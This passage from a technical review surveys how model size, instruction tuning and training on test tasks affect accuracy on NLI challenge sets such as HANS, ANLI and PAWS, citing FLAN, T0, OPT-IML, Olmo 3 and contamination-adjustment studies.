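Accuracy rose unevenly during training. Madaan and colleagues measured this with the rank correlation between training time and accuracy, which is 1 if every checkpoint beats the one before. On HANS it was 0.57 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.32 for the 8-billion-parameter model. On SNLI it was only 0.05 for the smaller model. A gain or loss between two neighbouring checkpoints on one of these sets could easily be reversed at the next checkpoint.

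Larger models also remember more of their training text, so their higher scores might come from having seen the test. Madaan and colleagues checked this with the two models they had trained themselves. They gave each test item a contamination score, the share of its tokens that belong to an eight-token sequence also found in the training data. They then calculated

estimated gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on items below the contamination threshold,

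and repeated this for a range of thresholds. If memorised items were raising the score, the gain would be clearly positive.

Almost nothing had to be removed from HANS because its sentences come from templates and hardly overlap with the training text. Large parts of SNLI and MNLI counted as contaminated at low thresholds, but accuracy was about the same without those parts. Madaan and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from premises, which the builders of these sets took from public texts. The test is less informative for ANLI because nearly every item shares at least one sequence with the training data, which leaves a tiny clean group with erratic accuracy at the strictest threshold. Word-for-word matching would also miss a paraphrased copy of a test set.

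### Larger models as task-specific classifiers

An older way to test the effect of scale is to fine-tune models on one task and then test them on that task's challenge sets. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) did this in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, with 19 models of between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. The models included RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which read text in both directions; GPT-2 and OPT, which generate text; and T5, which reads an input and then generates an output. T5's pretraining included some labelled tasks, so its results do not show the effect of plain text alone. Gupta and colleagues trained each model three times per dataset, with different random seeds. For the challenge sets, they considered only models that were at least 85% accurate on the ordinary test set, reasoning that nobody would deploy the others.

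The table gives the best score any qualifying model achieved on each set and how far that score is below the model's ordinary test accuracy.

| Challenge set | Best accuracy | Drop from the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment contrast set (film reviews) | 95.7% | 0.3 points |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% | None |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% | 21.9 points |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% | 21.1 points |
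| ANLI round 1 | 66.0% | 26.1 points |
| ANLI round 3 | 49.6% | 42.5 points |
| PAWS, Quora portion | 50.9% | 42.2 points |

The best of these models had overcome the broad rule that shared words mean entailment, but not its two special cases. (Gupta and colleagues also list 98.9% for HANS as a whole. That cannot be right, because the three parts are of equal size and their best scores allow at most about 80%.)

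Smaller models also still fail on the broad rule. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning reached 84.6% on MNLI but 52.4% on HANS, and only 9.5% on the non-entailment items for lexical overlap. A training method that finds and discounts shortcuts raised that last figure to 54.3% without changing the number of parameters, though results varied widely between runs and MNLI accuracy fell by about one point.

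Better training data also helped large models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI, a newer, higher-quality inference corpus. The model scored 78.3% on WANLI's own test set, below their 85% threshold, but its accuracy did not collapse on any part of HANS. MNLI therefore accounts for much of the failure of the models trained on it, as McCoy and colleagues had suspected.

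Results on PAWS give a similar reason to separate the effect of a model's size from that of its fine-tuning data. The best Quora-trained classifier scored 50.9% on the Quora portion of PAWS. Quora pairs with identical words are usually paraphrases, so fine-tuning on them teaches a classifier to treat shared words as evidence of paraphrase, which leads to errors on PAWS. A model without that training should be less likely to make those errors. Meta tested Llama 3 models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that neither the base nor the tuned checkpoints appeared to be affected by the word scrambling in PAWS, where their accuracy was similar to their accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs. Similar accuracy on both sets need not mean high accuracy on either, however, and the Llama models did much worse on adversarial versions of question answering and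 mathematics problems than on the ordinary versions.

### The CheckList plateau

Gupta and colleagues also tested the Quora-trained models on 53 CheckList tests, which Ribeiro and colleagues designed to check single skills with simple items. All 19 models scored above 89% on the ordinary Quora test. Their CheckList accuracy was much lower and varied widely, with the 125-million-parameter OPT at 51%. Every model scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the tests, and no model scored above 60% on seven tests covering five skills.

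Larger models generally did better. For example, the T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters beat the smaller T5s. But the improvement within each family levelled off well below perfect accuracy, and on several individual tests, accuracy fell by ten points from one size to the next larger one. In many of the cases where a model scored above 95%, smaller models in the same family did too, so scale wasn't responsible for those scores.

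Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B and Tülu-2-13B on the same Quora data to test whether newer models would get past this plateau. Tülu 2 is an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA 2, so the two are close to a matched pair. Neither outperformed the 11-billion-parameter T5.

Neither newer pretraining nor instruction tuning showed a benefit in this comparison, which covers only one task and one model size. Both models were also trained further on hundreds of thousands of Quora pairs before the test, which may have overwritten what instruction tuning had taught. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that instruction tuning leaves a resistance to shortcuts that survives training on a biased dataset.

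Without fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter base version of Mistral did not qualify for the main comparison. With solved examples in its prompt, it scored below 70% on ordinary inference data and failed on most of the inference challenge sets.

### Base checkpoints in 2026

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports more recent ANLI scores for eight language models on all three rounds. Two of the models are base checkpoints of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The prompt names the three labels and asks for one word. The model's answer is the label with the highest score after each label's average score over all items is subtracted, which corrects for label bias without using the correct answers.

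| Base checkpoint | Examples | ANLI round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | None | 63.0% | 50.1% | 47.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Five | 66.2% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | None | 74.0% | 61.1% | 56.8% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Five | 75.0% | 64.4% | 60.8% |

With no examples, the smaller Olmo model scores higher on round 3 than GPT-3 did with fifty examples and 25 times as many parameters. The larger model, Olmo 3 32B, also beats a RoBERTa classifier trained on ANLI, which scored 49.3% on round 2 and 45.5% on round 3. That comparison favors Olmo somewhat, because items in those two rounds were kept only if they had fooled RoBERTa models. On round 1, where items had to fool BERT instead, the classifier scored 73.5%, level with Olmo 3 32B.

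The highest scores in the study came from models with further training. Averaged over the three rounds without the correction, Qwen3.8-27B scored 75.2%, and Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, scored 77.9% on a subset of the items. Olmo 3 32B averaged 61.6% on the same measure. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Muse Glimmer 30B, which also had further training, scored 57.7% and 55.6%. These models come from different developers and differ in size and data, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of tuning.

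Olmo's pretraining data is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search it for the test items. They used the corpus of the previous version, Olmo 2, as an approximation. That corpus contained text from the premises of over 70% of the items in ANLI's first two rounds, which are based on Wikipedia, but only 2 to 4% of the longer hypotheses. Olmo was therefore trained on many of the source passages but very few of the hypotheses about them.

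### Accuracy without the nouns

A higher score on a challenge set could mean better inference or better use of the clues that remain in the set. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to tell these apart by deleting all the nouns from each item, after which people find many of the items difficult or impossible to label. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model kept:

*R* = 100 × (*s*₁ − *c*)/(*s*₀ − *c*),

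where *s*₀ is accuracy on the intact items, *s*₁ accuracy without nouns, and *c* chance. A model that drops to chance has *R* = 0.

Olmo 3 7B kept 68% on MNLI and 14% on ANLI, while Olmo 3 32B kept 70% and 19%. The 32B model was about ten points more accurate on intact ANLI items, but it still did nearly as well as the 7B model on fragments of MNLI. Increasing the model's size from 7 to 32 billion parameters did not reduce its ability to exploit the habits of MNLI's writers.

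A model that can use a clue does not necessarily depend on it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had new items written from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026, so no model could have trained on them. The writing instructions for 148 of these items ruled out the best-known giveaways, such as negation in contradictions. Olmo 3 7B scored 94.6% on these 148 items and Olmo 3 32B scored 98.0%, close to their results on new items in MNLI's style. Both models can evidently draw inferences without familiar clues. However, the items are easy, because the researchers kept only those whose human labels agreed with the intended one. The results therefore show competence on clear cases but are weak evidence of how the models would handle cases as difficult as ANLI's.

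### Whether examples are still needed

In the experiments with Megatron-Turing NLG and Llama 3.1, base models scored far below their ability when given no examples. For Olmo 3, however, five examples added only one to four points per round. If base models no longer need examples to show what they can do, zero-shot comparisons with tuned checkpoints would be fairer than before.

The correction for label bias accounts for little of the change. Without it, Olmo's zero-shot average on ANLI is about two points lower at both sizes. The wording of the prompt may matter more. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked for the label itself, whereas Madaan and colleagues asked for a letter, so the model first had to link each letter to a label.

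Another likely reason is that Olmo 3's base checkpoints have already been trained on instructions. Their midtraining data includes FLAN data that Ettinger and colleagues reused from the Olmo 2 mix. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes that the Olmo developers had removed their evaluation benchmarks' items from this data, including training items. That lowers the risk that the model was trained on the test questions, but it could still have learned from any remaining inference data how such questions are usually phrased and answered. Testing an Olmo 3 checkpoint from before midtraining with the same prompt would show how much of the zero-shot score depends on this.

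For a base model trained only on ordinary text, the evidence still favours including examples in the prompt. With examples, more parameters and more pretraining repeatedly bring large gains on HANS and ANLI, without any instruction tuning. The gains are smallest when a large model is fine-tuned on a dataset that rewards the shortcut, as the Quora-trained classifiers were.

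## Experiments that add instruction data while holding the tested task out

If a model scores higher on ANLI after training on other inference datasets, the gain may come simply from practice on the task. Researchers can rule this out by excluding every inference dataset from the instruction data. The tuned model then differs from its base version only in its training on other tasks, such as translation and summarisation, so any improvement on inference must come from that training.

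FLAN, T0 and OPT-IML, three projects from 2021 and 2022, used this design and reported ANLI scores. In all three, tuning raised ANLI accuracy at the largest size tested, but it usually raised accuracy on ordinary inference sets much more. This suggests that tuning mostly taught the models the task rather than resistance to shortcuts.

### FLAN

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* starts from LaMDA-PT, Google's 137-billion-parameter base model, pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Google's researchers turned it into FLAN in four steps:

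1. They gathered 62 public datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task.
2. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that phrase the task as an instruction. Up to three of the ten turn the task around, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review is positive.
3. They ended each classification prompt with a list of the allowed answers. Otherwise a model might spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes" and so appear to prefer "no".
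4. Before testing inference, they removed all inference datasets from the mixture, along with all paraphrase datasets, which they considered too similar. They then trained the base model on the rest, for at most 250 million tokens.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" finetuned a separate model for each type of task it tested, leaving that type out of the instruction data, so "FLAN" refers to several models. The one tested on ANLI was not finetuned on SNLI, MNLI or PAWS.

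| ANLI | Base, no examples | FLAN, no examples | Base, five examples | FLAN, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 39.6% | 47.7% | 39.0% | 44.2% |
| Round 2 | 39.9% | 43.9% | 37.5% | 41.6% |
| Round 3 | 39.3% | 47.0% | 40.7% | 42.8% |

Without examples in the prompt, instruction tuning added about 8 points on rounds 1 and 3, and 4 points on round 2. FLAN's scores are averages over eight templates, with a standard deviation under 1.5 points in each round. The larger GPT-3, also without examples, scored within about two points of chance on rounds 2 and 3, well below FLAN. On round 3, FLAN also beat a fine-tuned BERT-Large classifier, which scored 43.5%.

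FLAN's lead over its base model shrank to between 2 and 5 points when both were given examples, partly because the examples lowered FLAN's ANLI scores. They still raised its average across all the inference sets.

The two checkpoints also received different prompts. The researchers considered the base model unsuited to instructions, so they gave it the wording that OpenAI had optimised for GPT-3. The difference in prompts could have widened or narrowed the gap, and it is hard to know which.

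### What in the mixture helped

Google's researchers tested how much task variety matters by holding out inference, commonsense reasoning and factual question answering, then adding the seven remaining task clusters to the training data one at a time. Average accuracy on the held-out tasks rose with every cluster except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at the seventh. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved the average by almost 10%. The number of templates per dataset made little difference.

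These averages mix ANLI with easier sets and other tasks, so they do not show how much more variety helps on adversarial items.

Training on many tasks, even without instructions, might also explain the gains. To test this, the researchers removed the instructions from the training data but kept them in the test prompts. The results below are averages over ANLI's three rounds, RTE, and CB (a small inference set with three labels). The base model's average is calculated from its individual scores.

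| Training data | Average on five inference sets |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 47.0% |
| Inputs and answers only | 50.5% |
| Inputs and answers, with the name of the task and dataset | 52.8% |
| Full instructions (FLAN) | 56.2% |

Training without any instructions produced more than a third of FLAN's improvement on inference. When the test prompt also used the dataset name instead of an instruction, the third model reached 60.2%, higher than FLAN. Most of that advantage came from CB, which has only 56 validation items, so the difference is weak evidence of which method is better.

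### T0 and the number of prompts

BigScience, an open research collaboration, ran a similar experiment on a much smaller model. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) started from the 11-billion-parameter T5. T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text, so they used a version trained further, on 100 billion tokens, to predict the next word.

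Webson and colleagues trained T0 on 39 datasets with prompts from the P3 collection. Volunteers wrote these prompts, and the organisers encouraged variety. One prompt for the Quora data is written as if by a site administrator asking whether to merge two posts. Webson and colleagues held out inference and three other types of task, choosing inference partly because most people can do it without training for it.

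The table gives the median accuracy across all test prompts. The prompts contain no solved examples, and the model's answer is the option it scores highest. T0++ is a version of T0 trained on 55 datasets, none of them for natural language inference.

| Model | ANLI round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | RTE | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion, untuned | 32.9% | 32.9% | 33.8% | 51.8% | 33.9% |
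| T0, 3 billion | 33.7% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 64.1% | 50.0% |
| T0, 11 billion, one prompt per dataset | 40.1% | 38.2% | 39.3% | 79.2% | 50.9% |
| T0, 11 billion | 44.7% | 39.4% | 42.4% | 81.2% | 78.6% |
| T0++, 11 billion | 49.8% | 44.5% | 46.4% | 84.8% | 83.9% |

The untuned model performed at chance on all five sets. After tuning, it beat the zero-shot scores of GPT-3, a model 16 times its size, by 4 points on round 2 and 8 points on round 3.

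The 3-billion-parameter T0 did better on RTE and CB than the untuned 11-billion-parameter model, but it stayed at chance on every round of ANLI. At that size, tuning evidently taught the model something about inference that did not help on adversarial items.

Unlike FLAN, T0 trained on paraphrase data. Webson and colleagues defended this by arguing that two sentences are paraphrases only if each entails the other. One of them read through ANLI and RTE and found almost no entailed pairs that were also paraphrases. This answers the concern that the paraphrase data had given T0 practice at inference.

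T0's training mixture includes PAWS, a paraphrase dataset in which shared words are a poor guide to meaning, and reading questions that people wrote to fool particular models. T0 may have learned from these datasets not to rely on surface clues, so its ANLI scores are weaker evidence than FLAN's about what ordinary instruction data can do.

The T0 paper also varied the number of training prompts per dataset and measured the median and interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of accuracy across test prompts on 11 held-out datasets. Training on one prompt per dataset raised accuracy substantially but did not consistently narrow the spread. Increasing this from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised the median on 8 datasets and narrowed the spread on 7. Adding prompts that change the task, such as asking for a question that fits a given answer, brought the average to 8.0. This raised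 the median on 9 datasets and narrowed the spread on 8.

Prompt variety improved prompt robustness somewhat but mattered less for accuracy. Training with one prompt per dataset produced 60 to 80% of T0's accuracy gain on ANLI and over 90% on RTE.

The effect of adding datasets is less clear. According to the paper's text, the median rose on all five inference sets when the number of training datasets increased from 39 to 49, and again when it increased to 55. The full results match this for the second step, but for the first they show declines on ANLI round 3, CB and RTE, with RTE falling from 81.2% to 65.0%. The spread narrowed on only one of the five sets at the first step and two at the second.

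Webson and colleagues also gave GPT-3 ten of their RTE prompts. It scored 58.8% with one and close to chance with the other nine. They suggest that T0 may be more robust to wording, and its much higher median shows that it works with more prompts. But GPT-3's interquartile range was only 1.3 points, because nearly all its scores were close to chance. A narrow spread is a good sign only when accuracy is high, and even then it can mean that the instruction has little effect on the model's answers. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) found that T0 often does well when the prompt describes the wrong task.

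### OPT-IML at two sizes

Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) make the closest of the three comparisons in *OPT-IML*. They tuned two sizes of OPT, Meta's family of base models, on about 1,500 tasks from eight collections, including those behind FLAN and T0. Tuning used about 2 billion tokens. They held out all inference tasks and searched for text shared between training and test tasks, reviewing about 14,000 suspicious task pairs by hand.

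They gave the base and tuned models the same FLAN templates and averaged over all of them, which removes the difference in prompts that complicates FLAN's own results. | ANLI | Examples | OPT 30B | OPT-IML 30B | OPT 175B | OPT-IML 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | None | 33.3% | 38.5% | 33.3% | 46.1% |
| Round 1 | Five | 33.3% | 36.5% | 34.0% | 48.0% |
| Round 2 | None | 33.3% | 37.5% | 33.3% | 43.5% |
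| Round 2 | Five | 33.6% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Round 3 | None | 33.5% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 43.8% |
| Round 3 | Five | 33.5% | 38.3% | 34.6% | 44.1% |

Before instruction tuning, a nearly sixfold increase in model size made almost no difference to ANLI scores. After tuning, the larger model scored 4 to 8 points higher without examples in the prompt and 6 to 12 points higher with them. The larger size apparently gave the model some ability that improved its ANLI scores only after tuning.

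The base models' zero-shot scores are identical at both sizes on all three ANLI rounds, and also on MNLI, SNLI and CB. On CB both scored 8.9%, or 5 items out of 56, far below chance. Both probably gave almost every item the same label, one that is rare in CB. If so, tuning helped partly by correcting label bias. Five examples raised the base models' CB scores to 54% and 59%, but the models stayed close to chance on ANLI, MNLI and SNLI, so label bias was not their only problem.

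Scores also depended on which collection the test prompts came from. Without examples in the prompt, OPT-IML 175B scored four to five points lower on each round of ANLI with prompts from T0's collection than with prompts from FLAN's. Its lead over the base model fell from 10–13 points to 4–8 points.

StoryCloze, a story-completion task, shows how large this effect can be. With a prompt that developers had refined for base models, OPT 175B scored 82.9% and OPT-IML 175B scored 83.3%. Averaged over prompts from T0's collection, OPT scored 57.0% and OPT-IML scored 95.0%. Tuning made little difference to accuracy with the refined prompt, but it made the model work with many other wordings. Iyer and colleagues therefore suggest that tuning reduces the need for prompt engineering.

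Tuning can also leave a model dependent on the format it trained on. Iyer and colleagues retested a version of T0 with five solved examples in the prompt, a format absent from its tuning. Its accuracy on RTE fell from 80.2% to 47.3%, and its ANLI scores fell to chance. OPT-IML had not trained with examples either, but it performed well with them. Iyer and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, since OPT handles input and output as one continuous text, while T5, the model T0 is built on, has separate parts for each.

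### Whether tuning harms small models

FLAN's developers instruction-tuned models of five sizes. Instruction tuning improved average accuracy on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered it at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. The developers suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, making it worse at new tasks.

T0's results contradicted this almost immediately, since tuning helped at 11 billion parameters and even at 3 billion. Webson and colleagues suggested that the results differed because T5's fill-in-the-gap pretraining might be a better starting point than next-word prediction, and because their prompts were more varied than FLAN's.

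In OPT-IML, Iyer and colleagues found large gains at 30 billion parameters and no sign of a size threshold. They had no held-out comparison at or below 8 billion parameters, where FLAN's losses occurred, so their results can't rule out a threshold there.

*Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. It reports tuning BLOOM, a multilingual family of next-word predictors, at sizes from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, again without inference data. Tuning improved average zero-shot accuracy on held-out tasks even in the smallest model, and the benefit grew with size. Tuning therefore does not always harm small models, and next-word pretraining cannot fully explain the harm where it does occur. The amount of tuning may be another reason, since the tuned BLOOM models, called BLOOMZ, were tuned on about 13 billion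 tokens, some fifty times as many as FLAN.

These averages do not show that small models became better at adversarial items, because T0 with 3 billion parameters would also count as a success on average, even though it failed on ANLI.

BLOOMZ was also sensitive to the language of its instructions. On XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, the largest model scored about 53% with English instructions but only about 40% when people had translated them into the language of the test item. Its tuning data combined texts in many languages with English instructions. Adding machine-translated instructions to that data recovered some of the loss but lowered accuracy with English instructions by about four points.

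### Gains on ANLI and on ordinary inference sets

If tuning had taught these models to resist shortcuts, the gap between their scores on ordinary and adversarial items should have narrowed. The table gives the change in accuracy from base to tuned checkpoint, in percentage points, with ANLI averaged over its three rounds.

| Tuned model | Examples | ANLI | MNLI | SNLI | RTE | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
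| FLAN 137B | None | +6.6 | +15.4 | +9.7 | +5.0 | +21.2 |
| FLAN 137B | Several | +3.8 | +17.1 | +7.6 | +9.1 | +48.2 |
| T0 11B | None | +9.0 | Not reported | Not reported | +29.4 | +44.6 |
| OPT-IML 30B | None | +5.2 | +27.4 | +26.6 | +22.4 | +71.1 |
| OPT-IML 30B | Five | +3.8 | +20.3 | +26.7 | +13.2 | +27.5 |
| OPT-IML 175B | None | +11.1 | +29.3 | +31.1 | +27.1 | +66.5 |
| OPT-IML 175B | Five | +10.8 | +30.9 | +31.9 | +19.0 | +25.0 |

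The gain on ANLI is smaller than the gain on every ordinary set, except that FLAN improved less on RTE than on ANLI when given no examples. Its base model had already scored 73.3% on RTE, however. CB is so small that one item is worth almost two points, so its exact figures don't mean much. MNLI and SNLI have thousands of items, and OPT-IML's gains on them are two to seven times its gains on ANLI.

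Instruction tuning widened the gap between scores on ordinary items (MNLI) and adversarial ones (ANLI). With examples in the prompt, FLAN's base model scored 43.7% on MNLI and 40.7% on ANLI round 3, a gap of 3 points. FLAN scored 60.8% and 42.8%, a gap of 18 points. OPT 175B was near chance on both sets, while OPT-IML 175B, its instruction-tuned version, scored 20 points higher on MNLI.

A model that guesses on every item has no gap between easy and hard items, but one usually opens as the model learns the task. Many ANLI items are also hard for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. The gap after tuning therefore does not show that tuning made the models rely more on shortcuts.

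ANLI is also an awkward test for these models because its writers aimed to fool classifiers trained on SNLI and MNLI. FLAN, T0 and OPT-IML had no instruction data from either dataset, so they had less opportunity to learn the habits the writers were exploiting, and ANLI is mainly a hard inference test for them.

FLAN's paraphrase results are more informative, because PAWS targets a known heuristic. The FLAN model used for this test was trained without paraphrase or inference data. With examples in the prompt both before and after tuning, tuning raised accuracy from 58.9% to 73.5% on ordinary Quora pairs and from 53.5% to 66.2% on the Wikipedia portion of PAWS. The gains of 14.6 and 12.7 points are similar, so here too the model seems to have learned the task in general from tuning.

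Still, FLAN cannot have been judging the PAWS pairs by word overlap alone. A model that did so would call nearly all of them paraphrases and score about 44%, while one that always answered "no" would score 56%. FLAN scored ten points above that 56%, and its base model scored slightly below it. Learning the task evidently helped FLAN judge some pairs that word overlap gets wrong, though its accuracy remained lower on PAWS than on the Quora pairs.

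None of the three projects reported results on HANS, which would show more directly whether tuned models had stopped using the overlap rule for inference. Webson and Pavlick mention preliminary tests in which their models did reasonably well on it. But they studied both tuned and untuned models, so the remark does not isolate the effect of tuning.

The base models in these experiments were also weak by current standards. On ANLI round 3 without examples, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model beats FLAN by almost ten points. Much of the benefit of tuning in 2021 and 2022 came from improving models that scored at or near chance, so a current base model may have less to gain. Olmo 3 is unsuitable for testing this because its midtraining data already includes FLAN data. A new experiment would need a strong base model pretrained without instruction data, and a tuning mixture that, unlike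 the later Flan 2022 mixture, contains no inference datasets.

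## When the instruction data contains the tested tasks

FLAN's and T0's developers kept inference datasets out of training so that they could test inference fairly. Developers who want the best general model have no reason to exclude them, and many widely used instruction-tuned models were trained on the tasks that challenge sets test. Such training is legitimate as long as the test items stay out of the training data. But a tuned model may beat its base version on ANLI or PAWS because it was trained on thousands of similar items with their answers.

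### What the collections contain

*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes Flan 2022, the data used to fine-tune Google's Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM models. It combines the original FLAN data (Flan 2021), all of P3, and Super-NaturalInstructions, a large set of NLP tasks with written definitions. It also includes some reasoning, dialogue and programming data. The task counts below follow each project's own definition of a task, so they are only roughly comparable.

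| Collection | Tasks | Of these, in Flan 2022 | Training data for the tested tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2021 | 62 | 62 | SNLI, MNLI, ANLI, PAWS |
| P3 | 62 | 62 | ANLI, PAWS, adversarial question answering |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,613 | 1,556 | SNLI, MNLI, ANLI, PAWS |
| Flan 2022 | 1,836 | All | All of the above |
| Tülu 3 | Not organised by task | Not applicable | Depends on its sample of Flan 2022 |
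| Alpaca | Not organised by task | Not applicable | None taken from these datasets |

A model is not always trained on every dataset in a collection. T0's developers trained it on P3's PAWS and adversarial question-answering data but kept ANLI for testing. The standard split of Super-NaturalInstructions also reserves its entailment tasks for testing. Flan-T5 was trained without such a restriction. HANS is not among Flan 2021's 62 datasets, and T0's developers excluded it from training along with all other inference data.

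About a tenth of the supervised examples in Tülu 3, a recent open mixture, come from Flan 2022. A model tuned on Tülu 3 has therefore had less training on NLP benchmark tasks than Flan-T5, but probably some.

Stanford researchers released Alpaca in 2023. An OpenAI model wrote its 52,000 instructions and answers, starting from a small set of human-written examples. Alpaca contains no converted NLP datasets, so a model tuned on it alone gets no labelled PAWS pairs. The OpenAI model could still have written some inference exercises.

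Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on each of the older collections and on Flan 2022. They averaged zero-shot accuracy over eight datasets that Flan 2022 covers, four of them inference sets. The model tuned on Flan 2022 scored 73.8%, compared with 70.5% for P3, 68.4% for Flan 2021 and 50.3% for Super-NaturalInstructions. On MMLU, which is not in Flan 2022, the scores in the same order were 50.3%, 46.1%, 41.4% and 35.6%. Flan 2022 led Super-NaturalInstructions by 23.5 points on the tasks it covers and by 14.7 points on MMLU. Practice on the tested tasks may explain some of the larger lead, but Flan 2022 also helped on a test it does not cover.

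Other tasks can help even when the tested task is in the mixture. Longpre and colleagues kept the eight datasets in every mixture and varied the number of additional tasks. Accuracy on those eight rose until the mixture had about 200 tasks, then declined. Larger models peaked later and declined less.

### Higher scores and imported heuristics

ANLI's training and test items come from the same three rounds of writing, so they have similar passages and tricks. A model trained on them can learn which kinds of inference ANLI's writers favoured. A model trained on PAWS can likewise learn that two sentences with swapped names usually differ in meaning. Learning either pattern would raise scores on the matching test set, but the model might still rely on shortcuts on other data.

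Figures from Gupta and colleagues suggest how large such an effect could be. They gave the base version of Mistral 7B eight solved examples from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The model scored 83.5% on ordinary BoolQ items but only 52.5% on the BoolQ contrast set, where experts had edited the items. The best classifier trained on BoolQ scored about 89% and 79.3% on the same two sets. Training on BoolQ may account for much of the 27-point difference on the contrast set, but the classifier was also a different kind of model. Its contrast set score also doesn't show whether it would handle edited items from another dataset.

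Training on MNLI could have the opposite effect on HANS. Suppose an instruction mixture includes 30,000 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs, chosen at random. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, about 165 of them would be labeled "entailment" and have every hypothesis word in the premise. Only about 10 would be counterexamples that could not also be explained by a negation missing from the hypothesis. The tuned model would receive a smaller amount of the same biased evidence that taught earlier classifiers to rely on word overlap.

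This is a hypothesis, since none of the projects above tested whether MNLI has this effect within a large instruction mixture. There are reasons to doubt it. PAWS contains tens of thousands of pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, so a mixture with both datasets also has plenty of evidence against the overlap rule. A large base model may also have learned enough syntax in pretraining that so few biased examples don't matter.

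Results from ordinary fine-tuning show that the choice of inference data matters. The T5 that Gupta and colleagues trained on WANLI did not break down on HANS, and it scored 70.1%, 58.9% and 52.7% on ANLI's three rounds. Those scores are three to five points above the best of their qualifying models trained on older inference datasets, although the WANLI model was no larger than the largest of them. But each of these models was trained on a single dataset, so the result might not hold for a mixture of a thousand tasks.

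A direct test would be to tune the same base model on two mixtures that differ only in whether they include MNLI and SNLI. If the hypothesis is right, the model trained on them should do worse on HANS's non-entailment items once label bias is accounted for. It might still do better on ANLI, because it was trained on more inference examples. An average over both challenge sets could hide both effects.

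### Adjusting for training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, propose giving every model the same, sufficient amount of training on a task before testing it, so that models with different amounts of prior practice can be compared. They use "training on the test task" to include putting instruction data in pretraining and even choosing pretraining text by its effect on benchmark scores, which are different from leaking test items into training.

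They applied the method to 56 base models of between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about then began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. To separate the effect of a model's age from that of its pretraining compute, they fitted

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*,

where *A* is accuracy and *C* is compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Below the threshold *c*ₑ, models score at the chance level *r*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and *ε* is random error. The coefficient *θ* is therefore the average advantage of newer models at equal compute.

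Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model for three passes over the same data. They used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests, and about 600,000 problems for mathematics. The table shows the gap between newer and older models, in percentage points, before and after this fine-tuning.

| Test | Before | After |
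|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge with lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag with lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU Pro (ten options per question) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Only the last two gaps remained statistically significant after the adjustment. The older models gained much more from the extra training than the newer ones, which suggests that the newer models had already received similar training.

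Leaked test questions probably don't explain the newer models' lead. With cloze scoring, which omits the lettered list of answers, newer and older models did about equally well on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have done better in both formats. They seem to have become better at answering lettered questions.

To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created a known difference in how much models had trained on the tasks. They fine-tuned a copy of each sufficiently large older model for one pass over the task data, and the copies then outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they trained the copies and the originals further on the same data, both gaps shrank to 0.6 points.

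The adjustment could also have favoured older models, for instance if the learning rate suited them better. To check, the researchers picked the best of five learning rates for each newer model but kept the original settings for the older ones. The gap on MMLU was still only about half a point. Accuracy after adjustment still rose steadily with compute, so the models had not all reached the same maximum score.

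The adjustment data may need to match the test closely. The fine-tuning questions mostly had four options, while MMLU Pro has ten. When the researchers reduced MMLU Pro to four options, adjustment cut the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

### Applying the adjustment to base and tuned checkpoints

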